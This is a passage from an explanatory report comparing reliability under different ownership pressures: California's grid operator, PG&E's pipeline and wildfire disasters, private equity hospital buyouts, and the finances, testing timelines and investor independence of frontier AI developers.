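| Just-in-case | Low | Many | A mild day with plenty of spare generating capacity | Operators become complacent |
| Just-on-time | High | Many | Sellers refuse to deal with the ISO, so it asks a third party to step in | Operators misjudge something in the rush |
| Just-for-now | High | Few | The state turns off water pumps to free 600 megawatts | Quick fixes use up the options that remain |
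| Just-this-way | Operators force it down | Almost none | The ISO orders rolling blackouts | Somebody doesn't obey |

The third-party deals and the water pump shutdowns both happened during the crisis. An ISO manager told PBS that power started flowing once a third party joined the negotiation, and he thought the sellers doubted that California's utilities could pay. Oil & Gas Journal's *California struggles again to keep the lights on* reported that turning off the pumps eased an emergency one morning, but that the ISO could ask the water department for only limited help and had no guarantee of another 600 megawatts the next day.

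A nuclear plant can mostly stay in the first mode. *A control room metric for evaluating success and failure in high reliability crisis management* (2017) describes how guards and gates keep the plant's surroundings stable, how it runs at a steady output regardless of demand, and how operating rules that bind every plant shield it from competitive pressure. Its staff can therefore rely on standard procedures. A grid operator can't prevent a distant fire from cutting a line or a heatwave from raising demand, so it has to vary its methods to keep output steady. Good operators recognize patterns, keep possible scenarios in mind and work out which one fits.

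Many organizations had to cooperate for this to work. De Bruijne and van Eeten found that the ISO's operators often got the information, resources and authority they needed only at the last minute, through informal deals with people at other companies, deals those companies would not normally have accepted. De Bruijne concludes that people in such a network do trade reliability against other goals but stop when the system is in immediate danger, whereas in the older theory an organization like PG&E never made that trade.

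### Why improvisation was not a safe substitute

The researchers admired the operators but did not recommend the arrangement. Each mode has its own danger, and operators most wanted to avoid the just-for-now mode. Running a generator that is overdue for repair may keep the power on that afternoon but cause a breakdown the next week. Roe also argues that people who spend months on quick fixes lose their skills because they have no time to develop better practices.

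Roe and Schulman (2008), in *High Reliability Management*, followed the ISO's control room from 2001 to 2006. They thought its reliability was in danger by 2004, well after the crisis had passed. That October the ISO introduced software that calculated the cheapest way to balance supply and demand every five minutes, partly to reduce the need for operators' judgement. *Transitioning to Autonomy* (Schulman, 2015) reports that one early error called for 5 million megawatts, more than a hundred times the state's usual demand. Later errors were less obvious, and operators began adjusting their own demand forecasts to get sensible instructions from the program.

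A later, larger system went further in removing slack, the spare megawatts that operators had used to correct errors. One operator complained that it "squeezes every megawatt out of the system" and left only the reserves to help with. Roe and Schulman worried that the market's managers would see the operators coping and conclude that they could cope with less.

In August 2020 the ISO ordered rolling blackouts again, during a heatwave. Experts disagreed about the causes, and one told KQED's *What Caused August's Rolling Blackouts?* that the ISO's account was misleading. The blackouts were brief, and two episodes in about twenty years is not a bad record. But we can't tell how much of that record came from the ISO's improvisation and how much from rules the state introduced after the crisis. For example, the Los Angeles Times' *Revamp Helps State Cope With Energy Demand* reported that by 2006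 inspectors were visiting idle power plants to check that they were idle for genuine reasons.

California's grid therefore stayed reliable after it lost the protection of a single monopoly, at least for a time and at a high price. This is evidence against the strictest version of the claim that reliability requires insulation, but it is weakened by the fact that the ISO itself had no shareholders and nobody else could take over its job. Its suppliers competed, and the state's $10 billion kept them selling. The researchers also measured whether the power stayed on, which an operator can achieve while the equipment becomes more dangerous.

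The same researchers studied a company with much less protection, the Dutch mobile phone operator KPN Mobile. Between 1996 and 2001 it cut costs sharply under fierce competition while its customers increased sevenfold. De Bruijne and van Eeten report that the share of calls that went through rose steadily, and incidents affecting customers rose by only 50 per cent. KPN Mobile is a better example of reliability in a competitive market, although dropped calls rarely cause deaths.

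### The pipe under San Bruno

PG&E came out of bankruptcy in 2004 with its monopoly over wires and pipes intact. On the evening of 9 September 2010, one of its large gas pipes exploded under San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco. The explosion and fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, published its findings in 2011. In 1956 PG&E had laid a section of pipe with a defective weld that anyone inspecting it properly could have seen, and the company's records wrongly described the pipe as seamless. The flaw grew over the decades, and the weld gave way when badly planned electrical work at a terminal let the pressure rise. There were no automatic or remote-controlled valves nearby, so PG&E took 95 minutes to stop the gas.

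PG&E had a programme for finding weak pipes, but it relied on those faulty records and mostly looked for other kinds of damage. A high-pressure test would probably have exposed the weld. PG&E had never run such a test on the pipe, and state and federal regulators had exempted older pipes from the requirement.

The company had enough money for this work. Auditors working for the Public Utilities Commission found that, over the decade or so before the explosion, the company's gas transmission business took in about $430 million more than it needed to earn its authorized return and spent over $100 million less on its pipelines than the commission had allowed for. PG&E could keep what it saved between price reviews, and the commission had not made sure it spent the money on pipelines.

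In 2015 the commission imposed penalties of $1.6 billion on PG&E, more than half of it for safety improvements that shareholders had to fund. A federal jury convicted the company in 2016 of five counts of knowingly breaking pipeline safety rules and one of obstructing the accident investigation. The judge imposed a fine of $3 million, the legal maximum, and five years' probation.

### The hook above the Feather River

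PG&E was still on probation when one of its power lines started the Camp Fire on 8 November 2018. The fire killed 85 people, more than any other wildfire in California's history, and destroyed most of the town of Paradise.

The district attorney of Butte County, where Paradise lies, reported in 2020 that a worn iron hook had caused the fire. The hook had hung from a transmission tower for nearly a century before it wore through and dropped a live cable against the steel. Sparks set fire to the dry vegetation below. PG&E had owned the line since 1930 and had not replaced the hook. According to the commission's investigators, nobody had climbed that tower to inspect it since at least 2001. PG&E checked the line from the ground and from helicopters, where a worn hook is hard to see. The district attorney also described how the company had reduced its inspections over the years.

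PG&E filed for bankruptcy again in January 2019, facing claims for tens of billions of dollars from the 2018 Camp Fire and earlier fires. In June 2020 it pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully starting a fire. The court fined it about $3.5 million, and no manager faced charges.

A company can prevent such fires by turning off its lines, and PG&E began doing so on a large scale. During one windstorm in October 2019, it cut power to more than 900,000 homes and businesses, some for days. The shutoff may well have saved lives, but it was also a failure by the Berkeley group's definition, which includes maintaining service.

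Probation seems to have changed little at first. William Alsup, the federal judge who supervised it, wrote in January 2022 that PG&E had started at least 31 wildfires during its five years on probation, killing 113 people. He called the company a continuing menace to California.

### Diablo Canyon

Diablo Canyon had a much better record under the same owner. It has never had an accident that released dangerous amounts of radiation, and its independent safety committee has repeatedly judged that PG&E runs it safely. The plant has had lapses, though. In 2009 staff discovered that one reactor had run for about 18 months with emergency cooling valves that would not have opened properly. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, listed this among the industry's near misses.

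The special pricing under which PG&E was paid only for the plant's output also ended. After the electricity crisis, regulators went back to basing prices on the plant's costs. The plant has avoided disaster under both arrangements, including the earlier one, when an idle day cost PG&E millions, but a few decades without a disaster is a very rough test of either.

In 2016 PG&E agreed to close the reactors when their licences ran out in 2024 and 2025. After the blackouts of 2020, California reversed that plan. It passed a law in 2022 that lets the reactors run until 2029 and 2030, with a state loan of up to $1.4 billion to help fund the extension. PG&E applied in 2023 for federal licences lasting another 20 years. Hausman's warning that owners may neglect a plant they expect to close soon applies here, because the plant spent six years preparing to shut. The same concern will return towards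 2030 unless the state decides early whether to extend the plant's life again.

### Investors, regulators or divisions?

PG&E had no competitors for its pipes and wires and still failed badly, so insulation from rivals did not make it safe. But it had shareholders throughout, so someone who thinks reliability depends on insulation from investors rather than rivals could count the case as support for that view.

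There is good evidence that investors' interests affected PG&E's spending. Besides the unspent pipeline money, Alsup pointed out in 2019 that the company had paid $4.5 billion in dividends while it was falling behind on trimming trees near its lines. It could have spent some of that money on more tree crews. Yet the same shareholders owned Diablo Canyon, where pressure for profit did not lead to a disaster.

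San Diego Gas & Electric, like PG&E, has shareholders and a monopoly, and the same state commission regulates both. Its lines started several destructive fires in 2007. It then built a dense network of weather stations, replaced wooden poles with steel ones and began turning off lines in dangerous winds. It had no comparable disaster in the next fifteen years. It also had a strong financial reason to be careful, because in 2017 the commission refused to let it charge customers for $379 million of its costs from the fires. Its territory is much smaller than PG&E's and has far less forest, which makes fires easier to prevent. Still, an investor-owned utility can evidently spend heavily on safety once neglecting it has become expensive.

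Weak regulation explains more of the difference between PG&E's own operations. Diablo Canyon has the resident federal inspectors that La Porte described, but the company's pipes and towers had none. Federal investigators of the San Bruno explosion blamed the state commission for failing to notice that PG&E's programme for finding weak pipes was inadequate, and said regulators had trusted the company blindly. Emails released in 2014 showed PG&E executives privately lobbying commission officials over which judge would hear one of the company's cases.

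Even with better inspectors, PG&E would also have found it harder to know the condition of its pipes and towers than that of its two reactors. The reactors are in one place, and everyone knows they are dangerous. But PG&E has thousands of miles of pipe and tens of thousands of towers, and a bad weld or a thin hook costs the company nothing until it fails.

PG&E's later disasters don't necessarily mean that a reliable organization decayed. The Berkeley group studied the grid's control rooms and the nuclear plant, not the gas pipes. When the researchers arrived, the faulty weld had been in the ground for some thirty years and the hook had been on its tower for more than sixty. *Organizing for Reliability* concedes that by studying subunits the team may have solved "the wrong problem precisely". PG&E's staff could also still perform very well in an emergency. After the 1989 San Francisco earthquake,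 the local power division restored service quickly, and its director explained that "mainly we supervisors just stayed the hell out of the way", according to *A control room metric for evaluating success and failure in high reliability crisis management*.

These causes probably acted together. Shareholders gave PG&E a reason to put off work when nobody would notice the neglect, and a weak regulator let it do so. PG&E had the same reason at its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, but inspectors were on site to notice. This suggests that supervision matters more than ownership, though one company with one nuclear plant is too small a sample to separate their effects with any confidence.

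## What happened to patients when private equity firms bought hospitals?

Hospitals offer a better test of how ownership affects behavior than PG&E, whose record can't show how it would have behaved under a different kind of owner. Private equity firms have bought hundreds of American hospitals since the early 2000s, while similar hospitals kept their owners. A hospital usually keeps the same rivals and regulators after the sale, but its new owner wants to sell it within a few years. Many of these hospitals were already for-profit, so the studies often compare one kind of investor with another.

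### How a buyout changes a hospital's finances

In a private equity buyout, the fund pays for the hospital mostly with loans, and the hospital has to repay them. Suppose a fund buys a hospital for $100 million, using $30 million from its investors and $70 million borrowed at 8 per cent. If the hospital earns $10 million a year before interest, it pays $5.6 million in interest and has $4.4 million left for new equipment, repairs and bad years.

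Borrowing magnifies the investors' gains and losses. If the fund sells the hospital for $120 million and repays the $70 million, its investors receive $50 million for their $30 million, a 67 per cent gain on a 20 per cent rise in price. If the hospital's value falls by 20 per cent, they lose two-thirds of their money. Once the value drops below $70 million, any further loss falls on the lenders. The investors therefore have little reason to fear a disaster more than an ordinary failure, much like the shareholders of Keeley's insured banks.

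The fund can also take money out before it sells the hospital. In a sale and leaseback, the hospital sells its buildings to a property company and then rents them. If the buildings in this example sell for $50 million and the lenders let the fund pay all of it to its investors, the investors are $20 million ahead, whatever happens to the hospital. If the rent is $4 million a year, the hospital has only $0.4 million a year left.

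*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) recounts how the private equity firm Carlyle bought the nursing-home chain HCR ManorCare in 2007 for about $6.3 billion, three-quarters of it borrowed, and sold the chain's buildings four years later for $6.1 billion. The chain could not keep up with its rent and interest, and it entered bankruptcy in 2018.

Most funds have to return their investors' money within ten years, so they usually resell a company after three to seven. Their managers typically keep 20 per cent of the profit, so they gain from any saving that raises the sale price, even if it later damages the hospital's reputation. But a fund can also bring better management and pay for equipment that the previous owner couldn't afford, so researchers have to measure the effect on patients.

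### More falls and infections

*Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes Associated With Private Equity* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) compared 51 hospitals bought by private equity firms with 259 similar hospitals that were not. It used 2009–2019 records of patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. The records included 662,095 stays at the acquired hospitals and 4,160,720 at the others. The comparison ran from three years before each sale to three years after.

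The main measure was hospital-acquired conditions, which are preventable harms that patients suffer during their stay, such as falls and infections. After a buyout, these rose by about a quarter relative to the comparison hospitals, or one extra case in every 2,200 stays.

| | Extra cases per 10,000 stays | Relative increase | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hospital-acquired conditions | 4.6 | 25.4% | Unlikely |
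| Falls and other injuries | 1.9 | 27.3% | Unlikely |
| Bloodstream infections from central lines | 1.5 | 37.7% | Unlikely |
| Infected surgical wounds, per 10,000 stays for the relevant operations | 16.0 | 147.8% | Yes |

Infections from central lines, which are tubes that run into a large vein, increased at the acquired hospitals even though those hospitals inserted 16.2 per cent fewer of them. Wound infections doubled at the acquired hospitals and fell at the others, but too few patients had the relevant operations to support a firm conclusion.

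Better record-keeping is unlikely to explain the increase. Medicare pays hospitals less when they report many of these conditions, so the new owners had no financial reason to record more of them. The two groups of hospitals had also followed similar trends before the sales. Kannan and colleagues still warn that they have not proved cause and effect, because funds choose which hospitals to buy.

The in-hospital death rate fell from 3.5 to 3.2 per cent at the acquired hospitals and from 3.5 to 3.3 per cent at the others. By 30 days after discharge, there was no clear difference between the two groups. Kannan and colleagues suggest that the acquired hospitals were treating patients who were less likely to die. Their patients had become slightly younger, and fewer qualified for Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. The acquired hospitals also transferred 12.2 per cent more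 patients elsewhere, and deaths after a transfer don't count towards the first hospital's death rate.

The transfers are a more convincing explanation than the age difference, which averaged only about five weeks. The extra falls and infections were too rare to affect the death rate much. If a tenth of them had been fatal, they would have added one death to the roughly 750 in-hospital deaths otherwise expected in every 22,000 stays.

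### Fewer staff in the emergency department

Miller's *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity*, written for Harvard Medical School, describes a 2025 study of emergency departments and intensive care by Kannan, Song and other researchers. The study compared 49 acquired hospitals with 293 others over the same years as the earlier study. It covered 1,007,529 emergency visits at the acquired hospitals, according to HealthDay's *Drop in hospital salaries staffing reported after private equity acquisitions* (2025).

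After a buyout, emergency department deaths rose by seven per 10,000 visits relative to comparison hospitals, an increase of 13 per cent on the earlier rate of 52. The acquired hospitals cut spending on salaries by 18 per cent in emergency departments and 16 per cent in intensive care. Across the whole hospital, the number of full-time employees fell by an average of 11.6 per cent.

The researchers think the staff cuts probably explain the deaths. This is plausible because an emergency patient may need several people at the bedside within minutes. Emergency departments also have limited control over which patients arrive, so the result is harder to attribute to a change in patients. But Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds* reports no significant difference in intensive-care deaths, despite similar cuts there. The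 hospitals were transferring more of their sickest patients, which may have hidden an increase. The two studies also share researchers, records and years, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

Some funds say they rescue struggling hospitals. Song told Miller that this can happen, but that on average funds have chosen financially healthier hospitals, which can carry more debt.

### Nursing homes and the choice of patients

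Gupta and colleagues compared 1,674 nursing homes bought by private equity funds with other profit-making homes. They followed 4.2 million Medicare patients on short stays and counted deaths during the stay and the next 90 days. A simple comparison suggested that a buyout raised deaths by about 2 per cent. After buyouts, however, the homes admitted healthier patients, who were less likely to have dementia or depression and needed less help with daily life, so the simple comparison would understate any increase in deaths.

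To get around this, Gupta and colleagues used the fact that people tend to choose a nearby home. They measured how much closer each patient lived to a fund-owned home than to any other home. Living five miles closer raised the chance of going to a fund-owned home by 2.6 percentage points, but was almost unrelated to how ill the patient was.

Suppose the death rate among people who live five miles closer is 0.05 percentage points higher. Distance changed the choice of only 2.6 in every 100 of them, so the difference must come from those few people, whose risk of death must be about 2 percentage points higher (0.05 divided by 0.026). The study's actual estimate was also about 2 points, or 11 per cent of the average risk. Gupta and colleagues calculate that this means roughly 22,500 extra deaths over twelve years.

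The method fails if, for some unrecorded reason, people who live near fund-owned homes are more likely to die. Adjusting for local income and poverty changed the result little, which is reassuring but doesn't rule this out. The estimate also applies most directly to patients who choose a home because it is the nearest.

Staffing is again a likely cause. Nursing assistants, who help patients walk and keep clean, worked 3 per cent fewer hours per patient after a buyout. Interest payments more than tripled, and quality fell mostly in homes with heavier financial obligations. Public programmes provide about 75 per cent of a typical home's revenue and pay a set amount per day regardless of quality, so a home that cuts staff keeps the money it saves.

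Rivals may have restrained the new owners. Gupta and colleagues cite research by Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta, which found that buyouts increased the availability of nurses in nursing homes with many competitors and reduced it in those with few. Competition on quality seems to have helped English hospitals in a similar way once the government fixed prices. This suggests that protection from rivals and protection from investors can have opposite effects, since the nursing homes did worst when they had impatient owners and little competition.

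### Studies that found no harm, or some benefit

In *Private Equity in the Hospital Industry*, Gao, Sevilir and Kim (2023) followed hospitals for up to eight years after a buyout. They found no increase in deaths or readmissions among patients with heart attacks, heart failure or pneumonia, and no more closures than at similar hospitals. The number of doctors, nurses and pharmacists fell at first but later recovered, while the number of administrative staff stayed about 20 per cent below its earlier level. If that pattern is typical, studies that stop after three years measure hospitals when clinical staffing is at its lowest.

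Patients were less satisfied, though Gao and colleagues found a similar decline when other for-profit companies bought hospitals. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *Study Shows Patient Care Experience Worsened After Private Equity Acquisition of Hospitals* (2025) describes research in which patients' experience kept getting worse each year after the sale, which makes a temporary disruption a less likely explanation.

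Cerullo, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions*, found a benefit for heart attack patients. At 257 acquired hospitals, the death rate within 30 days of a heart attack fell by 1.4 percentage points more than at hospitals that weren't acquired. They found no difference for stroke, heart failure, chronic lung disease or pneumonia. More than half the acquired hospitals belonged to one chain, the Hospital Corporation of America, which private equity funds bought in 2006. The estimate for acquired hospitals outside that chain also pointed to fewer deaths but could easily be due to chance.

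The 2023 study by Kannan and colleagues left out that chain because it was sold before the study's data began. This may explain part of the disagreement, but the studies also measured different things. A hospital can treat heart attacks well and still have too few staff to keep frail patients from falling. New owners also sometimes pay for better heart care. In Germany, *Hospital acquisitions and 30-day mortality after acute myocardial infarction and stroke* (2026) found that heart attack deaths fell after acquisitions, and that acquired hospitals became more likely to have a laboratory for examining and unblocking heart arteries. However, German acquisitions may not resemble American buyouts.

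The newest American result is less favourable. At a medical conference in May 2026, Stephen Mein presented a study in which the death rate among pneumonia patients rose by about 1 percentage point at acquired hospitals, according to the trade publication Respiratory Therapy. This conflicts with both Gao's and Cerullo's findings on pneumonia, and the study had not yet been peer reviewed, according to the medical information service epocrates. *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* (Dixit, Philips and colleagues, 2026) looked at family doctors' practices and found no meaningful change in how often patients were hospitalised.

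*Evaluating trends in private equity ownership and impacts on health outcomes* (Borsa, Bejarano and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the whole field and included 27 studies of quality. According to Health Exec's *Private equity-backed healthcare services bring more harm than good to patients*, 12 of these found harm, nine had mixed results, three found benefits and three were inconclusive. *An Update on Impacts of Private Equity Ownership in Health Care* (Karamardian, Jagtiani and colleagues, 2024) extended the review and again found mostly worse results, with possibly fewer readmissions. Such counts give weak and strong studies equal weight. Still, buyouts probably damaged basic care in many American hospitals. The evidence on deaths is stronger for nursing homes than for hospitals.

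### Safer workplaces after buyouts

Outside health care, buyouts seem to have made some workplaces safer. In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (2021), Jonathan Cohn, Nicole Nestoriak and Malcolm Wardlaw studied publicly traded American companies that private equity funds bought. Injury rates at these companies' workplaces fell by an estimated 11 to 15 per cent after the buyouts.

This is surprising because Cohn and Wardlaw found a link between debt and injuries. One possible explanation is that these companies no longer had to meet analysts' quarterly forecasts, a pressure that Caskey and Ozel associated with injuries. Fund managers who plan to sell in five years may be more patient than stock market investors, who react to results every three months.

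Another possible reason is that an injured worker costs the employer money through lost output and compensation claims, so a fund looking for savings may invest in preventing injuries. A nursing home loses much less money when an assistant has no time to help a resident walk. If this is right, investors seeking profit make an organization safer when the owner pays for harm and more dangerous when someone else does.

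### Steward Health Care

In 2010 the private equity firm Cerberus bought six struggling Catholic hospitals in Massachusetts and formed Steward Health Care. Steward sold the buildings in 2016 for about $1.2 billion, rented them back and expanded into other states. Cerberus gave up its ownership in 2020, reportedly with a profit of around $800 million.

In October 2023 a woman bled to death after giving birth at one of Steward's Boston hospitals. The *Boston Globe* reported that the hospital lacked the small metal coils doctors use to stop such bleeding because the supplier had repossessed them over unpaid bills. Steward filed for bankruptcy in May 2024 with about $9 billion in debts and future rent, and closed two Massachusetts hospitals that summer.

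Her death is a clear example of how a hospital's debts can harm a patient. One case doesn't show how often this happens, or whether the hospitals would have done better under another owner. They were in financial trouble before Cerberus bought them and might have closed sooner without it. Steward also had to operate through the pandemic, and Cerberus had left almost four years before the company went bankrupt.

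### Does the finding apply to companies with venture capital?

Venture capital funds buy shares in young companies that they hope will grow very fast. Like private equity funds, they invest other people's money and usually have to return it, but their investments work differently.

| | Buyout of a hospital | Venture investment in a new company |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the money | Mostly loans that the hospital must repay | Mostly new shares, with nothing to repay |
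| Who receives it | Mostly the previous owners | The company, which spends it on growth |
| What the company sells | An established service | A new technology |
| How investors get out | Usually by reselling the company | By selling the company or listing its shares on a stock exchange |

The difference between debt and shares matters most. A hospital with debt owes interest even in a bad year, so it may cut staff to pay it. A company that has sold new shares owes its investors no fixed payment, and the money gives it slack, at least at first. But a company with $60 million in the bank that loses $3 million a month has 20 months to find more. It has little reason to save on wages and a strong reason to produce something impressive before the money runs out, so pressure from investors is more likely to make it shorten its tests than cut staff.

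Harm is harder to detect when a company's technology is new. Hospitals have known for decades roughly how many nurses a ward needs, and researchers could compare 51 acquired hospitals with 259 others. A company with a new product has no such benchmark, and there may be no similar company with different investors to compare it with.

Private equity purchases of hospitals most resemble start-up investments in how the investors exit. Whether they resell a hospital or list a start-up on a stock exchange, they profit from the price on the day they sell, and buyers can judge revenue more easily than safety. A disaster before that day would ruin the price, so investors have good reason to prevent one that might come soon, but much less reason to pay for protection against one that might come ten years later. Founders who keep control of a company can resist this pressure from investors, and a listing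 may replace it with pressure from the stock market.

So we can't use the 25 per cent increase in falls and infections to predict how dangerous a venture-funded company will be, and staff cuts to pay interest are a risk only if the company borrows heavily. But a venture-funded company faces the same temptation to neglect harm that buyers can't see and other people will bear. At a frontier AI developer, the strength of that temptation depends on how long investors are willing to wait for returns and whether they can overrule managers.

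## How much money, time and freedom from investors do frontier AI developers have?

Five companies build most of the leading AI models outside China. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic makes Claude. Google DeepMind is the AI laboratory of Google, which Alphabet owns. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, runs its own laboratory. Elon Musk founded xAI, which is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX. The table compares these five developers with the exemplars.

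| | From rivals | From investors | From budget cuts | From deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control and the carriers | Yes: nobody could take over their work | Yes: no shareholders | No: Congress decided their funding | Mostly, in peacetime: they could stop flights |
| PG&E in the 1980s | Yes: customers could not leave | Partly: it had shareholders, but a regulator shaped their return | Partly: customers covered approved costs | Partly: from 1988 an idle reactor cost it over $2 million a day |
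| OpenAI | No: sales stalled after a weak model in late 2026 | Partly: a foundation appoints the board, but the company needs new money | Partly: over $130 billion in hand, but heavy losses | No: staff tested GPT-4o in about a week |
| Anthropic | No: customers pay by use | Largely: founders and a trust outvote other shareholders | Partly: $131.8 billion in hand, but $69.8 billion due within a year | No: it admits that models may arrive too fast to evaluate |
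| Google DeepMind | No: chatbots threaten Google's search business | Largely: two founders hold most of the votes in its parent | Partly: its parent earned over $130 billion in 2025, but decides the budget | No: Gemini 2.5 Pro came out three weeks before its safety report |
| Meta | No: it reorganized its AI work after Llama 4 disappointed users in 2025 | Largely: Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes | Partly: it earned about $60 billion in 2025, but still sought new capital | Partly: it postponed its largest Llama 4 model |
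| xAI | No: its chatbot, Grok, competes with all the others | Largely: Musk controls SpaceX | Partly: SpaceX raised $75 billion in June 2026, but also has rockets to pay for | No: Grok 4 came out six weeks before its safety report |

None of the developers is protected from rivals, and they have little protection from deadlines. But most are better protected from investors than PG&E was, and all have access to a great deal of money.

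### How rich are they?

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it went public in November 2026. Its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Revenue reached $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

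On paper, Anthropic lost $104 billion in those nine months, mostly because of an accounting charge. The company had borrowed money through notes that lenders could exchange for shares, and as its value rose, the notes became a larger liability. Its ordinary business came close to breaking even, with an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

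OpenAI sells less and loses much more. 杨's *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports, puts its third-quarter revenue at $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss at about $10.9 billion. The company expects to use $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that it had more than $130 billion at the end of September, so it could keep using cash at that rate for about three years.

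No utility of the 1980s had reserves as large as Anthropic's. The company's $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments was about eight times the inflation-adjusted cost of both Diablo Canyon reactors combined. The share sale then raised roughly another $79.4 billion for the company, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports, and six technology companies agreed to buy $26 billion of shares privately. Other developers can raise money on this scale. Meta was seeking up to $95 billion from investors in October, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026).

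PG&E needed its regulator's approval before customers would pay for a backup system. Anthropic could double its spending on safety without asking anyone.

However, the companies have already promised much of this money to suppliers, so it isn't slack. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic will pay SpaceX, a direct rival, about $3.1 billion a month once all the promised capacity is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue that quarter. OpenAI has committed to buy around $750 billion of computing power by the end of the decade.

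Developers' contracts to rent computers resemble the rent that some hospitals had to pay, after a buyout, on buildings they used to own. The payments are due whether or not sales grow, so a developer needs rapid growth to make them, and it gets growth mainly by releasing better models. It can also use the computers for safety tests, and might be able to resell some of the capacity. But its large bills still leave it with less freedom than you would guess from its bank balance.

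### Billions of dollars, but only weeks for testing

Developers have been releasing models faster. OpenAI took about 33 months to go from GPT-3 to GPT-4, another 29 to reach GPT-5 in August 2025, and another 13 to reach GPT-6 in September 2026. GPT-6.2 followed within three months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 5 in late July, with two versions in between, or about one release every eight weeks.

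Testing periods have shrunk too. OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Employees told the *Washington Post* that the company squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into one week in May 2024 and invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers only days with new models. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, had access to OpenAI's o3 for about three weeks before its release.

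OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient, and a shorter test isn't always a worse one. A thousand computers can run a million test questions on a model overnight. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some of its dangerous capabilities came to light only two months into testing. If a company releases a new version every eight weeks and starts testing each one when it finishes the last, a danger that takes two months to find will turn up just as the next version comes out.

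Extra money speeds up only the parts of testing that people can do at the same time. When testers find a fault, engineers have to change the model before the testers can check that the change worked and caused no new faults. If each round takes two weeks and a model needs four rounds, testing will take eight weeks, even with ten times as many testers. Similarly, an air traffic controller who closes a sector of airspace gains time that a larger budget couldn't provide at that moment.

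In the documents for its share sale, Anthropic warned that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. One reason is that Anthropic now uses its own models to help develop new ones. Faster research means less time between models, so the company could have more money but less time to test.

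On the day the shares began trading, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that before training and releasing new systems, the company would take "as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the same documents that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. He also notes its claim that it will lose to rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. Anthropic can keep its promise and follow its business plan only if safety testing keeps up with the research.

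### Promised computing power that did not arrive

Developers rarely publish what share of their staff and computing power they devote to safety, so most of what outsiders know comes from the developers' promises and from former employees.

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team never got close to that amount and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned that month. He said his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, told *Fortune* that the number of people at OpenAI working on the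 long-term safety of very powerful AI had fallen from about 30 to 16.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, safety's share of its computing power would have shrunk as the total grew. If a company gives safety 20 of its 100 units of computing power, and the total then doubles every year while the safety team keeps the same 20 units, safety's share falls from 20 per cent to 1.25 per cent after four years.

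OpenAI was raising billions of dollars during this period, so a lack of money doesn't explain why the safety team went short of computing power. Computing power was scarce, and other teams could not use the safety team's machines to build or run products. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that developers may spend too little on safety research because it is expensive and much of the benefit goes to rivals, who can use the findings without paying for them. It also argues that the race for market share distorts what companies spend their research money on. Trout works for an AI insurance company and proposes insurance as part of the remedy, but his point about shared benefits doesn't depend on that remedy.

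Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, compare AI developers with NASA before the loss of Challenger and Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. They argue that people who want to delay a release now have to prove that it is dangerous, when others should have to prove that it is safe. The reports from OpenAI fit this description. But Barkett and colleagues studied only disasters, which they chose because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that these cases can't show how often such pressure leads to disaster. Much of the evidence about OpenAI also comes from people who left unhappy, and OpenAI is only one of the five developers.

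### Five days in November 2023

On paper, few companies had stronger protection from investors than OpenAI did. It began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns, at 100 times their investment for the earliest ones. The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary and had a duty to put its mission, to make sure that advanced AI benefits everyone, ahead of profit. Microsoft committed about $13 billion but had no vote on the board.

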